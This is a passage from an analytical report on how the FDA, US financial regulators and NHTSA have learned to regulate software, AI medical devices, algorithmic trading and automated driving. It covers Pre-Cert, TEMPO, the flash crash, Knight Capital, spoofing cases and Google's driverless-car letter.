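The four criteria still left much to interpret. The FDA issued draft guidance in 2017, replaced it with a second draft in September 2019, issued the final version in September 2022, and revised it in January 2026. Over this period, the FDA considerably changed how it treated several kinds of software, although Congress did not change the criteria.

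| What the software does | 2019 draft | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a doctor several treatments, with reasons | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Offers a doctor one treatment, with reasons, where only one is clinically appropriate | Not a device | Device | Device, but no enforcement |
| Advises a doctor on a minor condition without showing its basis | Device, but no enforcement | Device | Device |
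| Advises a patient on a minor condition, with reasons | Device, but no enforcement | Device | Device |

The 2019 entries in the table were proposals. Other FDA policies, such as the one on wellness products, may exempt some of the software listed.

In the 2019 draft, the FDA proposed to match its oversight to the seriousness of the patient's condition. In 2022 it dropped this plan and read the statute more narrowly. It decided that software that gave a single answer, or the probability of a particular disease, did more than support recommendations. It took the same view of software for urgent decisions, such as programs that warn that a patient is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its main reason was automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, which may be worse when a doctor is in a hurry.

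Automation bias is a real problem, but the statute may not have allowed the FDA to address it this way. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the law. The statute does not require that a doctor have two recommendations to choose from. But the fourth criterion is about reliance, and a doctor who sees only one recommendation may well be more inclined to rely on it.

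The 2026 revision was a compromise. When only one answer is "clinically appropriate", the FDA still regards the software as technically a device but exercises enforcement discretion. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". This could matter a great deal, because doctors often disagree about whether a patient has only one reasonable treatment.

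Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Cooley calls the updates incremental, and Covington thinks the FDA kept its overall approach. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, partly because the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products the same day. The next day, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The decision support guidance looks fairly incremental on its own, but all the January changes reduced the burden on companies. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the two revised documents would promote innovation in AI, although Gonzalez and Newberger note neither one specifically mentions AI.

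### Reviewing firms instead of products

Guidance could change which software the FDA reviewed, but the agency also had to work out how to review products that change every few weeks. One of the experiments Cortez describes used outside certifiers. The FDA had long lacked the staff and expertise to review sophisticated software in depth, and it hoped independent bodies could check whether companies followed good practices.

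The FDA tested firm-level review in the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, which it launched in July 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. The agency planned to examine each company's record on matters such as product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity. A company that did well would get a shorter review for its products, or none for some low-risk ones. In return, it would monitor how the products performed in use and share the results.

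Assessing companies rather than individual products has some appeal, because a company with good testing practices will probably test its next update well too, while FDA officials may learn little about version 20 from reviewing version 1. But good companies also make bad products, and a firm's quality is hard to measure. Large companies can also more easily afford the procedures and paperwork that impress an assessor. In 2018 three Democratic senators questioned whether the FDA had the authority to run the programme.

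The 1976 law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and has no provision for excusing a device because its maker is excellent. A De Novo decision wouldn't solve this, because it creates a category that any company can use, whether or not the FDA has certified that company. The FDA's precertification pilot ended in September 2022. On its page *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, the agency concludes that rapidly changing technologies could benefit from a new form of regulation, but that this would require new legislation, which Congress has not passed.

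Cortez argued in 2019 that the FDA's experiments needed evaluation. The FDA published its findings from the Pre-Cert pilot and did not let the pilot continue as unofficial policy. But it learned more about the limits of its authority than about whether well-run firms make safer software, and it could have recognised much of the legal problem in 2017 by reading the statute.

### Approving changes in advance

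The FDA had more success with a narrower idea, which it proposed in 2019. A company could describe future changes to its device in its original application, and the FDA would approve the changes and the product together. Otherwise, a company normally needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for AI because developers may want to retrain a model whenever they get more data.

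Such a description is called a predetermined change control plan. The company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. After clearance, it can make those changes without returning to the FDA, as long as it follows the plan. Congress added these plans to the device law as section 515C in December 2022, three months after Pre-Cert ended. The FDA cited this section in a clearance letter for UpDoc and added that the company needs a new clearance for a major change in intended use.

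UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change. Some are minor, such as adding Spanish instructions or altering the colours of a graph. Others could matter more to patients, such as raising the maximum insulin dose that a doctor can configure, or adding sliding scales that match the dose to a blood sugar reading. The updated software must pass all of its automated tests, and imported data must exactly match values entered by hand. The company must also keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. These requirements give the FDA a written standard to enforce if something goes wrong. But the company runs the tests itself, so the plan's value depends on the quality of the tests that the FDA agreed to beforehand.

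Companies don't yet use change control plans widely. Of the 86 AI devices Innolitics counted for the second quarter of 2026, 12 had records that mentioned one. Twelve of the 510(k) clearances were "special" ones, which companies use to modify their own cleared devices. These modifications were sometimes substantial, and included different outputs, new groups of patients and new links to clinical systems.

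These figures count new authorisations in one quarter, not the devices already on the market, so they don't show that about one AI device in seven gets an update. They also leave out changes that a company judged too small to report and changes made under an approved plan, so the 12 special clearances are a minimum count of that quarter's changes. To learn how often AI devices change, the FDA would need each company to report every new version, including those that need no clearance.

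### The TEMPO pilot

In December 2025 the FDA announced a more ambitious experiment, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, or TEMPO. It accompanies ACCESS, a scheme in which Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays providers for improving patients' health. A company in TEMPO can sell its device to those providers before the FDA authorises it.

Under the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), a company asks the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, such as premarket authorisation and the rules for studies of unapproved devices. It can also ask for relief from the rules on informed consent and ethics committees. In return, it collects data on patients' health, reports new risks and injuries at agreed intervals, and eventually applies for ordinary authorisation. The FDA planned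 to choose up to about ten US-based companies in each of four areas: two covering heart, kidney and metabolic disease, one covering chronic muscle or joint pain, and one covering depression or anxiety.

TEMPO avoids the legal problem that stopped Pre-Cert. The FDA says it won't enforce certain requirements while participants collect evidence, but it doesn't claim that they have met the statutory test. This needs no new law, but the companies still depend on the agency's discretion. In *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the FDA warns that it has not evaluated the effectiveness of the chosen devices for their uses in the pilot.

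The FDA chose the pilot's first participant, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom, in July 2026. By August 21 the pilot had four participants, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. The other three were Cadence, which makes a tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication; SonderMind, which has an app for depression and anxiety; and Limbic, which offers therapy through an AI voice agent. A clinician oversees Limbic's 20-minute phone sessions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

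The FDA said it would choose only devices without a potential for serious risk, which is an open-ended standard. A voice agent that treats people with significant depression could do serious harm if it missed a sign that someone was suicidal. Clinical oversight should reduce this danger, but how much depends on how closely clinicians follow the calls.

The pilot's evidence may also be weaker than it seems. The FDA expects participants to propose performance goals and a statistical plan, but its notice doesn't require a randomised control group. Many people with depression get better without treatment, so improvement after ten sessions would not show that the sessions caused it. Ordinary market data has the same problem, which Wansley's randomised experiments would solve. TEMPO could still help the FDA detect injuries, learn who stops using a product, and find faults that appear only when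 many people use it.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces new text, images or speech instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department afterwards told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI.

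UpDoc appears to contradict this. In June 2026 the company announced clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, as McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports. The FDA's summary of the December 2025 clearance mentions voice and text conversations and a component called the UpDoc Agent, but no language model. Innolitics was not certain that the announcement and the summary referred to the same version of the product.

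If they did, it is probably because the language model only handles the conversation. Innolitics thinks the model turns what a patient says into structured data, and conventional software then calculates the dose within limits set by the doctor. That would explain why the FDA accepted d-Nav as a predicate, and perhaps why it doesn't count UpDoc as a generative AI device. The language model could still cause an injury, for example by recording a blood sugar reading of 115 as 150. None of the six kinds of change in UpDoc's plan mentions replacing the language model.

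Other products come close to the line without clearly crossing it. In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. But according to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026), the product finds and locates abnormalities, much as older software does. Software that drafts radiology reports would be a clearer case. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company release from late November, announces a designation for such a product, which gives the company closer contact with FDA reviewers but not permission to sell it.

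According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the August paper contains 26 questions. One idea is to assess generative AI somewhat as hospitals and licensing boards assess doctors. The FDA can't test every possible conversation, so it might test a product on a broad set of benchmark cases before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. But a doctor who passes an exam usually has many related abilities that the exam didn't test, and a language model may not.

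The FDA is also considering confidential files in which AI developers could describe their foundation models. A company that builds a medical product on somebody else's model often can't explain that model to the FDA, and the developer may not want to reveal its secrets to the company. These files would be voluntary, so they would help only if developers cooperated.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is not guidance and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal authority to carry out its ideas. That omission is important after Pre-Cert. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments by early November, and that the FDA was still planning its policy.

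Many companies are keeping to administrative tools and other products that the FDA doesn't review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". The first applicant for a generative AI device would have to pay for the evidence and argue over the test, and later companies could then use its product as a predicate. If every company waits for another to go first, the FDA will have few cases to learn from.

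## How did financial regulators come to regulate algorithmic trading?

Financial regulators have learned about algorithmic trading mostly from accidents and from investigating firms afterwards. A trading firm can start using a new algorithm without any US regulator's approval, so financial regulators have had no applications to learn from, unlike the FDA, which often reviews a new medical device before a company can sell it.

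In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets some or all of the details of an order, such as its timing, price and size. A pension fund might use a simple program to split a large sale into small pieces to avoid pushing the price down. High-frequency traders use much faster programs to buy and sell thousands of times a day, usually for a tiny profit on each trade. They cancel most of their orders before anyone accepts them, because the prices they will offer keep changing.

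Three bodies oversee most of this trading in the United States. The SEC covers shares and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) covers futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that most brokers must join. It writes rules for its members, subject to the SEC's approval, and can fine or expel them.

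The ban on "manipulative or deceptive" devices in securities trading dates from 1934. Lawyers knew how it applied to someone who spread false rumours, or who secretly traded with himself to make a share look popular. But high-frequency traders place real orders that anyone can accept. If a firm offers 5,000 shares for sale and withdraws the offer 50 milliseconds later, it may be adjusting to a new price or trying to frighten other traders into selling. The exchange's records look the same either way, and Congress had set no minimum time for an order and no maximum rate of cancellation. The ban was also little help with faulty software, since a firm that loses control of its program isn't trying to deceive anyone.

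### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered in roughly the next ten. Staff of the SEC and CFTC published preliminary findings 12 days later and a full joint report on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The joint report, which *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quotes at length, traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

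At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It set its program to target sales each minute equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, the target for the next was 4,500.

This was risky because high volume doesn't always mean there are many buyers. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The extra volume made the program sell faster. Meanwhile the real buyers were disappearing. According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the joint report, traders were offering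 to buy about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, 15,000 by 2:40 and only about 1,000 a few minutes later.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms had stopped trading because they couldn't tell whether the prices they saw were real or a data error. Procter & Gamble's shares fell by 36%, although nothing had happened to the company. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share.

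High-frequency traders got much of the public blame. Berman thought they neither caused the crash nor steadied the market, but "did ride that wave down". Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade over four days and found that these firms traded much the same way during the crash as before it. Together with other short-term traders, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they were very unlikely to absorb a sale of 75,000.

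None of this obviously broke any law. In 2015 the US authorities did charge Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, with manipulating the E-mini market on that day and others. The joint report had not mentioned him. He later pleaded guilty, but it is still unclear how much he contributed to the crash.

The report also contained no policy recommendations, which surprised some people on Wall Street (CNNMoney 2010). But the SEC had already approved a pilot programme in which exchanges paused trading in a share for a few minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The pauses happened in about a dozen stocks over the first few months, and officials concluded from them that it would be better to stop trades outside a moving band of prices, and pause only if the price stayed at the edge of the band. The SEC approved this as a second pilot in 2012 and made it permanent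 in 2019. The two pilots are probably the best example in finance of an agency learning from experience in the way Sabel and Simon recommend, and it helped that every pause produced data within minutes.

Learning about the crash itself was much harder. The CFTC collected the E-mini records in a few weeks because the contract trades on one exchange, but the SEC needed about three months to combine the records of many stock exchanges into one database. In May 2010, the SEC had proposed a single audit trail of all orders, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until June 2020.

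### The Market Access Rule

The SEC proposed its main rule on automated trading, the Market Access Rule, in January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash that May. Stock exchanges only accept orders from registered brokers, so a hedge fund with its own algorithms has to trade under a broker's identification code. Some brokers let customers send orders under that code straight to an exchange without checking them first. Traders called this "naked" access, and the SEC proposed the rule to stop it.

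The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculates how much a faulty algorithm could trade before its broker noticed. If the algorithm sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

The SEC received 47 comment letters, nearly all of which supported its aim, and adopted the rule in November 2010. A broker must have controls that do the following:

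- Block orders that would take a customer over its credit limit or the broker over its own capital limit.
- Block orders that seem to be mistakes, because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders.
- Block orders that would break a rule that applies before trading, such as a ban on trading a particular share.
- Keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems.
- Send immediate reports of completed trades to the staff who watch for misconduct.

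The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", except that it can hand some of them over to a customer that is a registered broker and is better placed to run them. Several commenters wanted exchanges to check orders instead, since every order passes through an exchange. The SEC made brokers primarily responsible but let them use an exchange's tools. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

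These requirements are more specific than a ban on manipulation, but they still rest on the open-ended standard that controls be "reasonably designed". The SEC deliberately avoided a single test because a broker for small investors needs different controls from a broker for high-frequency traders. That makes sense, but it left brokers to guess how much was enough. Some weren't ready even for the clearest part, the credit and capital limits. Three industry groups asked for more time to set these up, and the SEC extended the deadline from July to the end of November 2011 (SEC, 2011).

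### Knight Capital

The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes what happened in unusual detail.

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide a customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

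In July 2012 Knight Capital installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on August 1. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. But a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When customers' orders reached that server on August 1, the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

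In 45 minutes, SMARS made about 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders, trading more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million. Other investors also traded at distorted prices, since 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

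The company settled in October 2013 without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12 million. The SEC (2013) announced it as the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. In its order, the agency set out what it thought the general wording required of Knight:

| What the rule requires | What the SEC found wrong at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block mistaken or duplicate orders | Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with the customer orders that had entered it |
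| Block orders above a capital limit | Staff had to watch a screen that could not stop orders and did not show the limits |
| Controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk | Knight required no second person to check new code, no retest of old code, and had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| Regular reviews | Knight mostly listed its existing controls, and did not ask what would happen if SMARS failed |
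| Annual certificate | The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied |

The finding on capital limits needed little interpretation, because the rule already required controls that stopped orders before they reached the market. The finding about a second technician was new. A brokerage could have read "reasonably designed" without concluding that two people had to check each installation, and it is easy to recommend a precaution after an accident it would have prevented. Still, Knight had plenty of warning. It had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on test data, and fixed only that fault. On the morning of August 1, before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg.

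Other brokers treated the order as advice about their own systems. The law firm WilmerHale's note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* says the order is specific to Knight's facts but advises brokers to consider whether their own controls are adequate. In 2015 FINRA published guidance on algorithmic trading that recommended similar precautions, including testing code and reviewing changes to it. The SEC added more detail in later settlements. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million, partly because it had set a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. By then a careful broker could find a fairly full set of working rules, although the Market Access Rule hadn't changed.

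One weakness of this gradual definition is that a firm can break the rule without knowing it. Knight had done so for about a year before the accident. Its compliance staff had concluded that the controls were good enough, and the SEC found the problem only after Knight had lost the money.

Knight's failure also helped persuade the SEC to adopt Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) in 2014. The rule requires exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading venues to test their systems, report serious failures to the SEC and correct them. The rule replaced a largely voluntary inspection programme that the SEC had run since about 1990, so informal practice became binding after more than 20 years. But Regulation SCI doesn't cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's router.

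### What is spoofing?

Spoofing is deliberate, so it needs a different kind of rule. Suppose a trader wants to sell ten oil contracts slightly above the current price. The trader places that order, then adds orders to buy hundreds of contracts at lower prices. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their prices, and one of them buys the ten contracts. The trader immediately cancels the large orders, and may then do the same in reverse to buy the ten contracts back more cheaply.

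In July 2010 Congress banned spoofing in futures markets and defined it as making a bid or offer that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts it. This definition is much more specific than "manipulative", but it could seem to cover a lot of ordinary trading, because traders often place orders they expect to cancel if the price changes.

The CFTC announced in November 2010 that it was considering a rule to clarify the ban on spoofing. The following March it dropped that plan and proposed guidance instead, which it finished in May 2013. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains that a trader must intend to cancel the order, so recklessness isn't enough. A single incident can count as spoofing, but a cancellation doesn't if it was part of a "legitimate, good-faith attempt to consummate a trade". The four examples of spoofing include placing orders to create a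 false appearance of demand and placing them to delay other people's trades.

Industry groups had asked for clearer limits. Some wanted the CFTC to require proof that the trader meant to mislead others, but the agency replied that Congress had not included this in the ban. Others wanted protection for any order that another trader could have accepted, even briefly, or for partly filled orders. The CFTC refused to exempt partly filled orders and said it would look at the trader's pattern of activity and market conditions. This let officials pursue new tactics but left traders with little certainty. A former CFTC head of enforcement complained in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Provides Guidance on Disruptive Practices (with Mocek Comment)* that the guidance was generally vague, although his main concern was a separate ban on disorderly trading near the close.

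Two months later the CFTC settled its first spoofing case, against Panther Energy Trading and its owner, Michael Coscia. They paid a $1.4 million penalty, gave up $1.4 million in profits and accepted a one-year trading ban. Coscia had made the trades between August and October 2011, when the ban on spoofing was in force but the guidance was only a draft.

Prosecutors then brought criminal charges against Coscia over the same trading. He used two programs to place more than 450,000 large orders over about ten weeks, according to Midpage's *United States v. Michael Coscia*. The programs' designer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy" and "pump the market" (Willkie, *Spoofing Conviction Upheld*, 2017). A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

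On appeal, Coscia argued that the spoofing ban was too vague to support a conviction. A&O Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction* reports his strongest point, that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible separated his intentions from theirs. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explains that the court distinguished a spoofer, who never wants the order to go through, from a lawful trader, who may plan to cancel it under some conditions but wants it to go through under others.

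The design of Coscia's programs clearly distinguished his cancellations from an ordinary trader's. The programs cancelled all the large orders if another trader accepted even part of one. An ordinary trader would be unlikely to withdraw an offer because someone had started to accept it. The trading records supported this distinction, since traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago exchange but only 0.08% of the large ones. The court could therefore decide this case sensibly without setting a general limit on cancellations.

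The court's test is harder to apply in some other cases. An industry group told the CFTC that traders sometimes order more than they need, to be sure of getting enough, and then cancel the rest. These traders would accept the whole order but hope they won't have to. The test also relies on evidence of someone's purpose. If a program learned from past profits to place and cancel orders, it might behave much like Coscia's, but no designer could testify that anyone had asked for a decoy.

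Prosecutors could also use older fraud laws. In 2019 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled in *United States v. Vorley* that spoofing can be wire fraud even if the trader never makes an explicit false statement. Some of the trading in that case happened before the 2010 ban came into force. The ban gave traders clearer warning than general fraud law, but prosecutors were no longer limited to charging violations of it. The courts' wider doctrine of fair notice governs how much warning the law must give.

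### Athena

The SEC had no specific ban on spoofing in shares, so it relied on the general ban on manipulation. In October 2014 it settled a case against Athena Capital Research, a New York firm. The SEC described this as its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm.

Nasdaq sets the closing price of each share through an auction at 4 p.m. Before the auction, it announces whether buyers want more shares than sellers are offering, or fewer. If buyers wanted more, Athena would agree to supply some of them at the closing price, and would buy shares in the ordinary market beforehand to cover the sale. This was legal, but in the last two seconds Athena's algorithm, which staff called "Gravy", bought heavily enough to push up the market price and therefore the closing price Athena would receive. Athena did this, or the reverse, with thousands of stocks over six months in 2009.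 Its trades often made up more than 70% of the market in those stocks during the final seconds.

Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. Traders had tried to influence closing prices long before computers, so the SEC didn't need a new legal theory. The SEC mainly showed that an old theory applied to trades made in two seconds, and that a firm's emails and code could prove manipulation when the trades alone might not. But Athena bought real shares from willing sellers, and because it settled, no court considered how much buying near the close counts as manipulation.

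### Regulation AT

The CFTC tried to write a detailed rule for futures markets. It asked for views in September 2013 and proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, in November 2015. The proposal would have required risk controls at trading firms, brokers and exchanges. It would also have required many firms that traded only with their own money to register with the CFTC, and firms to test and monitor their algorithms in specified ways.

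Firms would also have had to keep their source code, the written instructions that make up a program, and let CFTC or Justice Department staff inspect it on request. The agency wanted this because its staff may not be able to tell from a trading record why a program acted as it did. But the code may be a trading firm's most valuable secret, and officials normally needed a subpoena, which a firm can challenge, to get such material. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, objected that the plan removed this protection and that hackers might steal the code from the government. The fear of theft was reasonable, since hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings in 2016 and some traders used the stolen information.

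The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) revised its proposed rule on algorithmic trading in November 2016. Under the revision, officials would need the commissioners' authorisation, through a subpoena or a similar demand, to obtain a firm's source code, and only firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average would have to register. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo still opposed the rule, and he became the agency's head in 2017. The CFTC took no further action until it withdrew the proposal in June 2020.

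The industry lobbied hard, so this partly fits the entrenchment that Wansley describes, in which an industry grows strong enough to block a rule. But the source-code plan also offered too little benefit to justify the opposition it provoked. Prosecutors had convicted Coscia in 2015 with the help of his programmer's testimony, without any standing right to inspect code. The CFTC made both the inspection power and ordinary safety controls harder to get by combining them. Exchanges and firms had also improved their own controls during the long delay, which weakened the case for a detailed rule.

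In December 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) adopted three general principles for electronic trading. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. They must put all electronic orders through their own risk controls before trading, and they must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The agency mostly lets exchanges choose their controls, as long as those choices are reasonable. Exchanges know their systems better than the CFTC does, but they also earn fees from the firms they have to restrain.

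### The EU's written rules

The European Union set out many of its rules for algorithmic trading in advance, in its Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since January 2018, and in detailed technical standards that supplement it. Firms must tell regulators that they use trading algorithms and have a "kill" function that cancels all their orders at once. High-frequency traders must also keep time-ordered records of their orders.

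| | US shares: Market Access Rule | US futures: 2020 principles | EU: MiFID II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have controls | Brokers | Exchanges | Trading firms and exchanges |
| Testing of algorithms | No specific test | Exchange decides | Required before use, away from the live market |
| Kill function | Not mentioned | Exchange decides | Required |
| Warnings of possible trouble | No time limit | Exchange decides | Within five seconds |

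EU standards require a firm to limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself. When it reaches the limit, the system must switch off until a member of staff restarts it. Knight had no such limit on SMARS, and one might well have stopped its faulty orders. But the EU standards draw on accidents like Knight's, so their detail partly reflects what American regulators had learned from cases.

Written rules still leave important choices to firms. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest reached a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices across Europe briefly fell. The United Kingdom had kept the MiFID II requirements after leaving the EU, so Citigroup had to have limits on its orders, but it had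 set some of them badly and let the trader dismiss a long list of warnings without reading them all. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. They had to judge whether the controls were good enough, much as the SEC had with Knight.

### The SEC's withdrawn proposals

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics, meaning software that brokers and advisers use to predict or influence what their customers do. For example, a broker's app might learn which messages make customers trade more often, which would earn the broker more money. The rule would have required firms to find conflicts of interest like this one and eliminate them or neutralise their effect, instead of just disclosing them to customers.

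The SEC's proposal covered almost any algorithm, model or similar method that forecasts or guides an investor's behaviour. Critics argued that this could include a spreadsheet or a retirement calculator. The SEC had good reason to worry about apps that encourage excessive trading, but its definition was so broad that firms would have had to examine many harmless tools. In June 2025 it withdrew the proposal, along with a plan to extend Regulation SCI to the largest brokers, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act.

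The existing rules remain. PRIA's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* summarises a 2025 notice in which the SEC estimated that brokers each spend about $20,500 a year on hardware and software for the Market Access Rule. The estimated total is $10.25 million, which implies about 500 brokers. For customer-facing AI, the SEC still has its general rules on fraud and on acting in customers' interests. In March 2024 it used the fraud rules against two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI, and they paid a combined $400,000. False claims about AI are easy to recognise under the old law. It is harder to judge an app that truthfully and persistently encourages people to trade too much, and the SEC has no specific test for that.

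## How did the US road safety agency come to regulate automated driving?

Carmakers in the United States, like trading firms, can start using new software without federal approval. NHTSA can set vehicle safety standards and order recalls of defective vehicles. But it has no standard for how well an automated car must drive, so it has mostly regulated automated driving by investigating crashes and pressing for recalls.

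### The 1966 act

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966. It expected the new agency to write standards that would push carmakers to develop safer technology, as long as each standard was objective and practicable. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards. NHTSA doesn't approve a car before sale, but it tests some cars afterward.

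The act also covers defects that pose an "unreasonable risk" to safety. NHTSA can order a recall for such a defect even if the vehicle meets every standard. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst describe this power as almost an afterthought because Congress knew that faulty equipment caused few accidents.

Court rulings soon made it much easier for NHTSA to get cars recalled than to set standards. NHTSA lost six of the ten lawsuits over its rules between 1968 and 1978. In 1972 a federal appeals court rejected most of a rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because NHTSA had not specified its crash test precisely enough to give identical results every time. Courts also wanted evidence from real use that a technology was practicable, which was hard to get for equipment that carmakers didn't yet install.

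To justify a recall, NHTSA only had to show that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times. It didn't have to explain the failures or show that anyone had been hurt. A part could count as defective even if owners had misused it, as long as the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Congress strengthened the recall power in 1974, in the same law that banned a device motorists hated because it stopped their cars from starting until they buckled up. The number of recalled vehicles rose from about 15 million in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

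This probably wasn't the best way to save lives. A federal survey published in 2008 attributed only 2.4% of accidents to the condition of the vehicle. But the law professor Cary Coglianese told the Senate in 2013 that the data don't support the supposed retreat from rulemaking. Mashaw and Harfst accept that NHTSA returned to writing rules around 2000, but argue that the new rules mostly required what carmakers were already doing. For example, about 98% of existing stability control systems already met the standard NHTSA set in 2007.

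### The letter to Google

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how to certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The company wanted to leave them out because a passenger might use them to override the software's better decision. Many standards required equipment to be near the driver, and the regulations defined a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control.

NHTSA (2016) replied that February and agreed to treat the software as the driver, since nobody in the car could drive it. Google got less from the letter than a news report in Fortune (2016) suggested in calling this a major step toward winning approval for autonomous vehicles. One standard requires warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that they could be "visible" to the software, but it had no test for this and so couldn't conclude that the car complied. Another standard requires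 a brake that works by foot control. Software can't operate one, and NHTSA could not change the plain words of a regulation by letter. It would have to make a new rule, and in the meantime it invited Google to apply for exemptions.

The interpretation covered only the car that Google had described, and NHTSA could revoke it if new facts emerged. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo later that year, eventually put its software in ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals. This solved the legal problem, and Waymo can put such a car on the road without any federal test of its driving. A company that removes the brake pedal needs NHTSA's permission, even if its software is better.

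### Voluntary policies and the Nuro exemption

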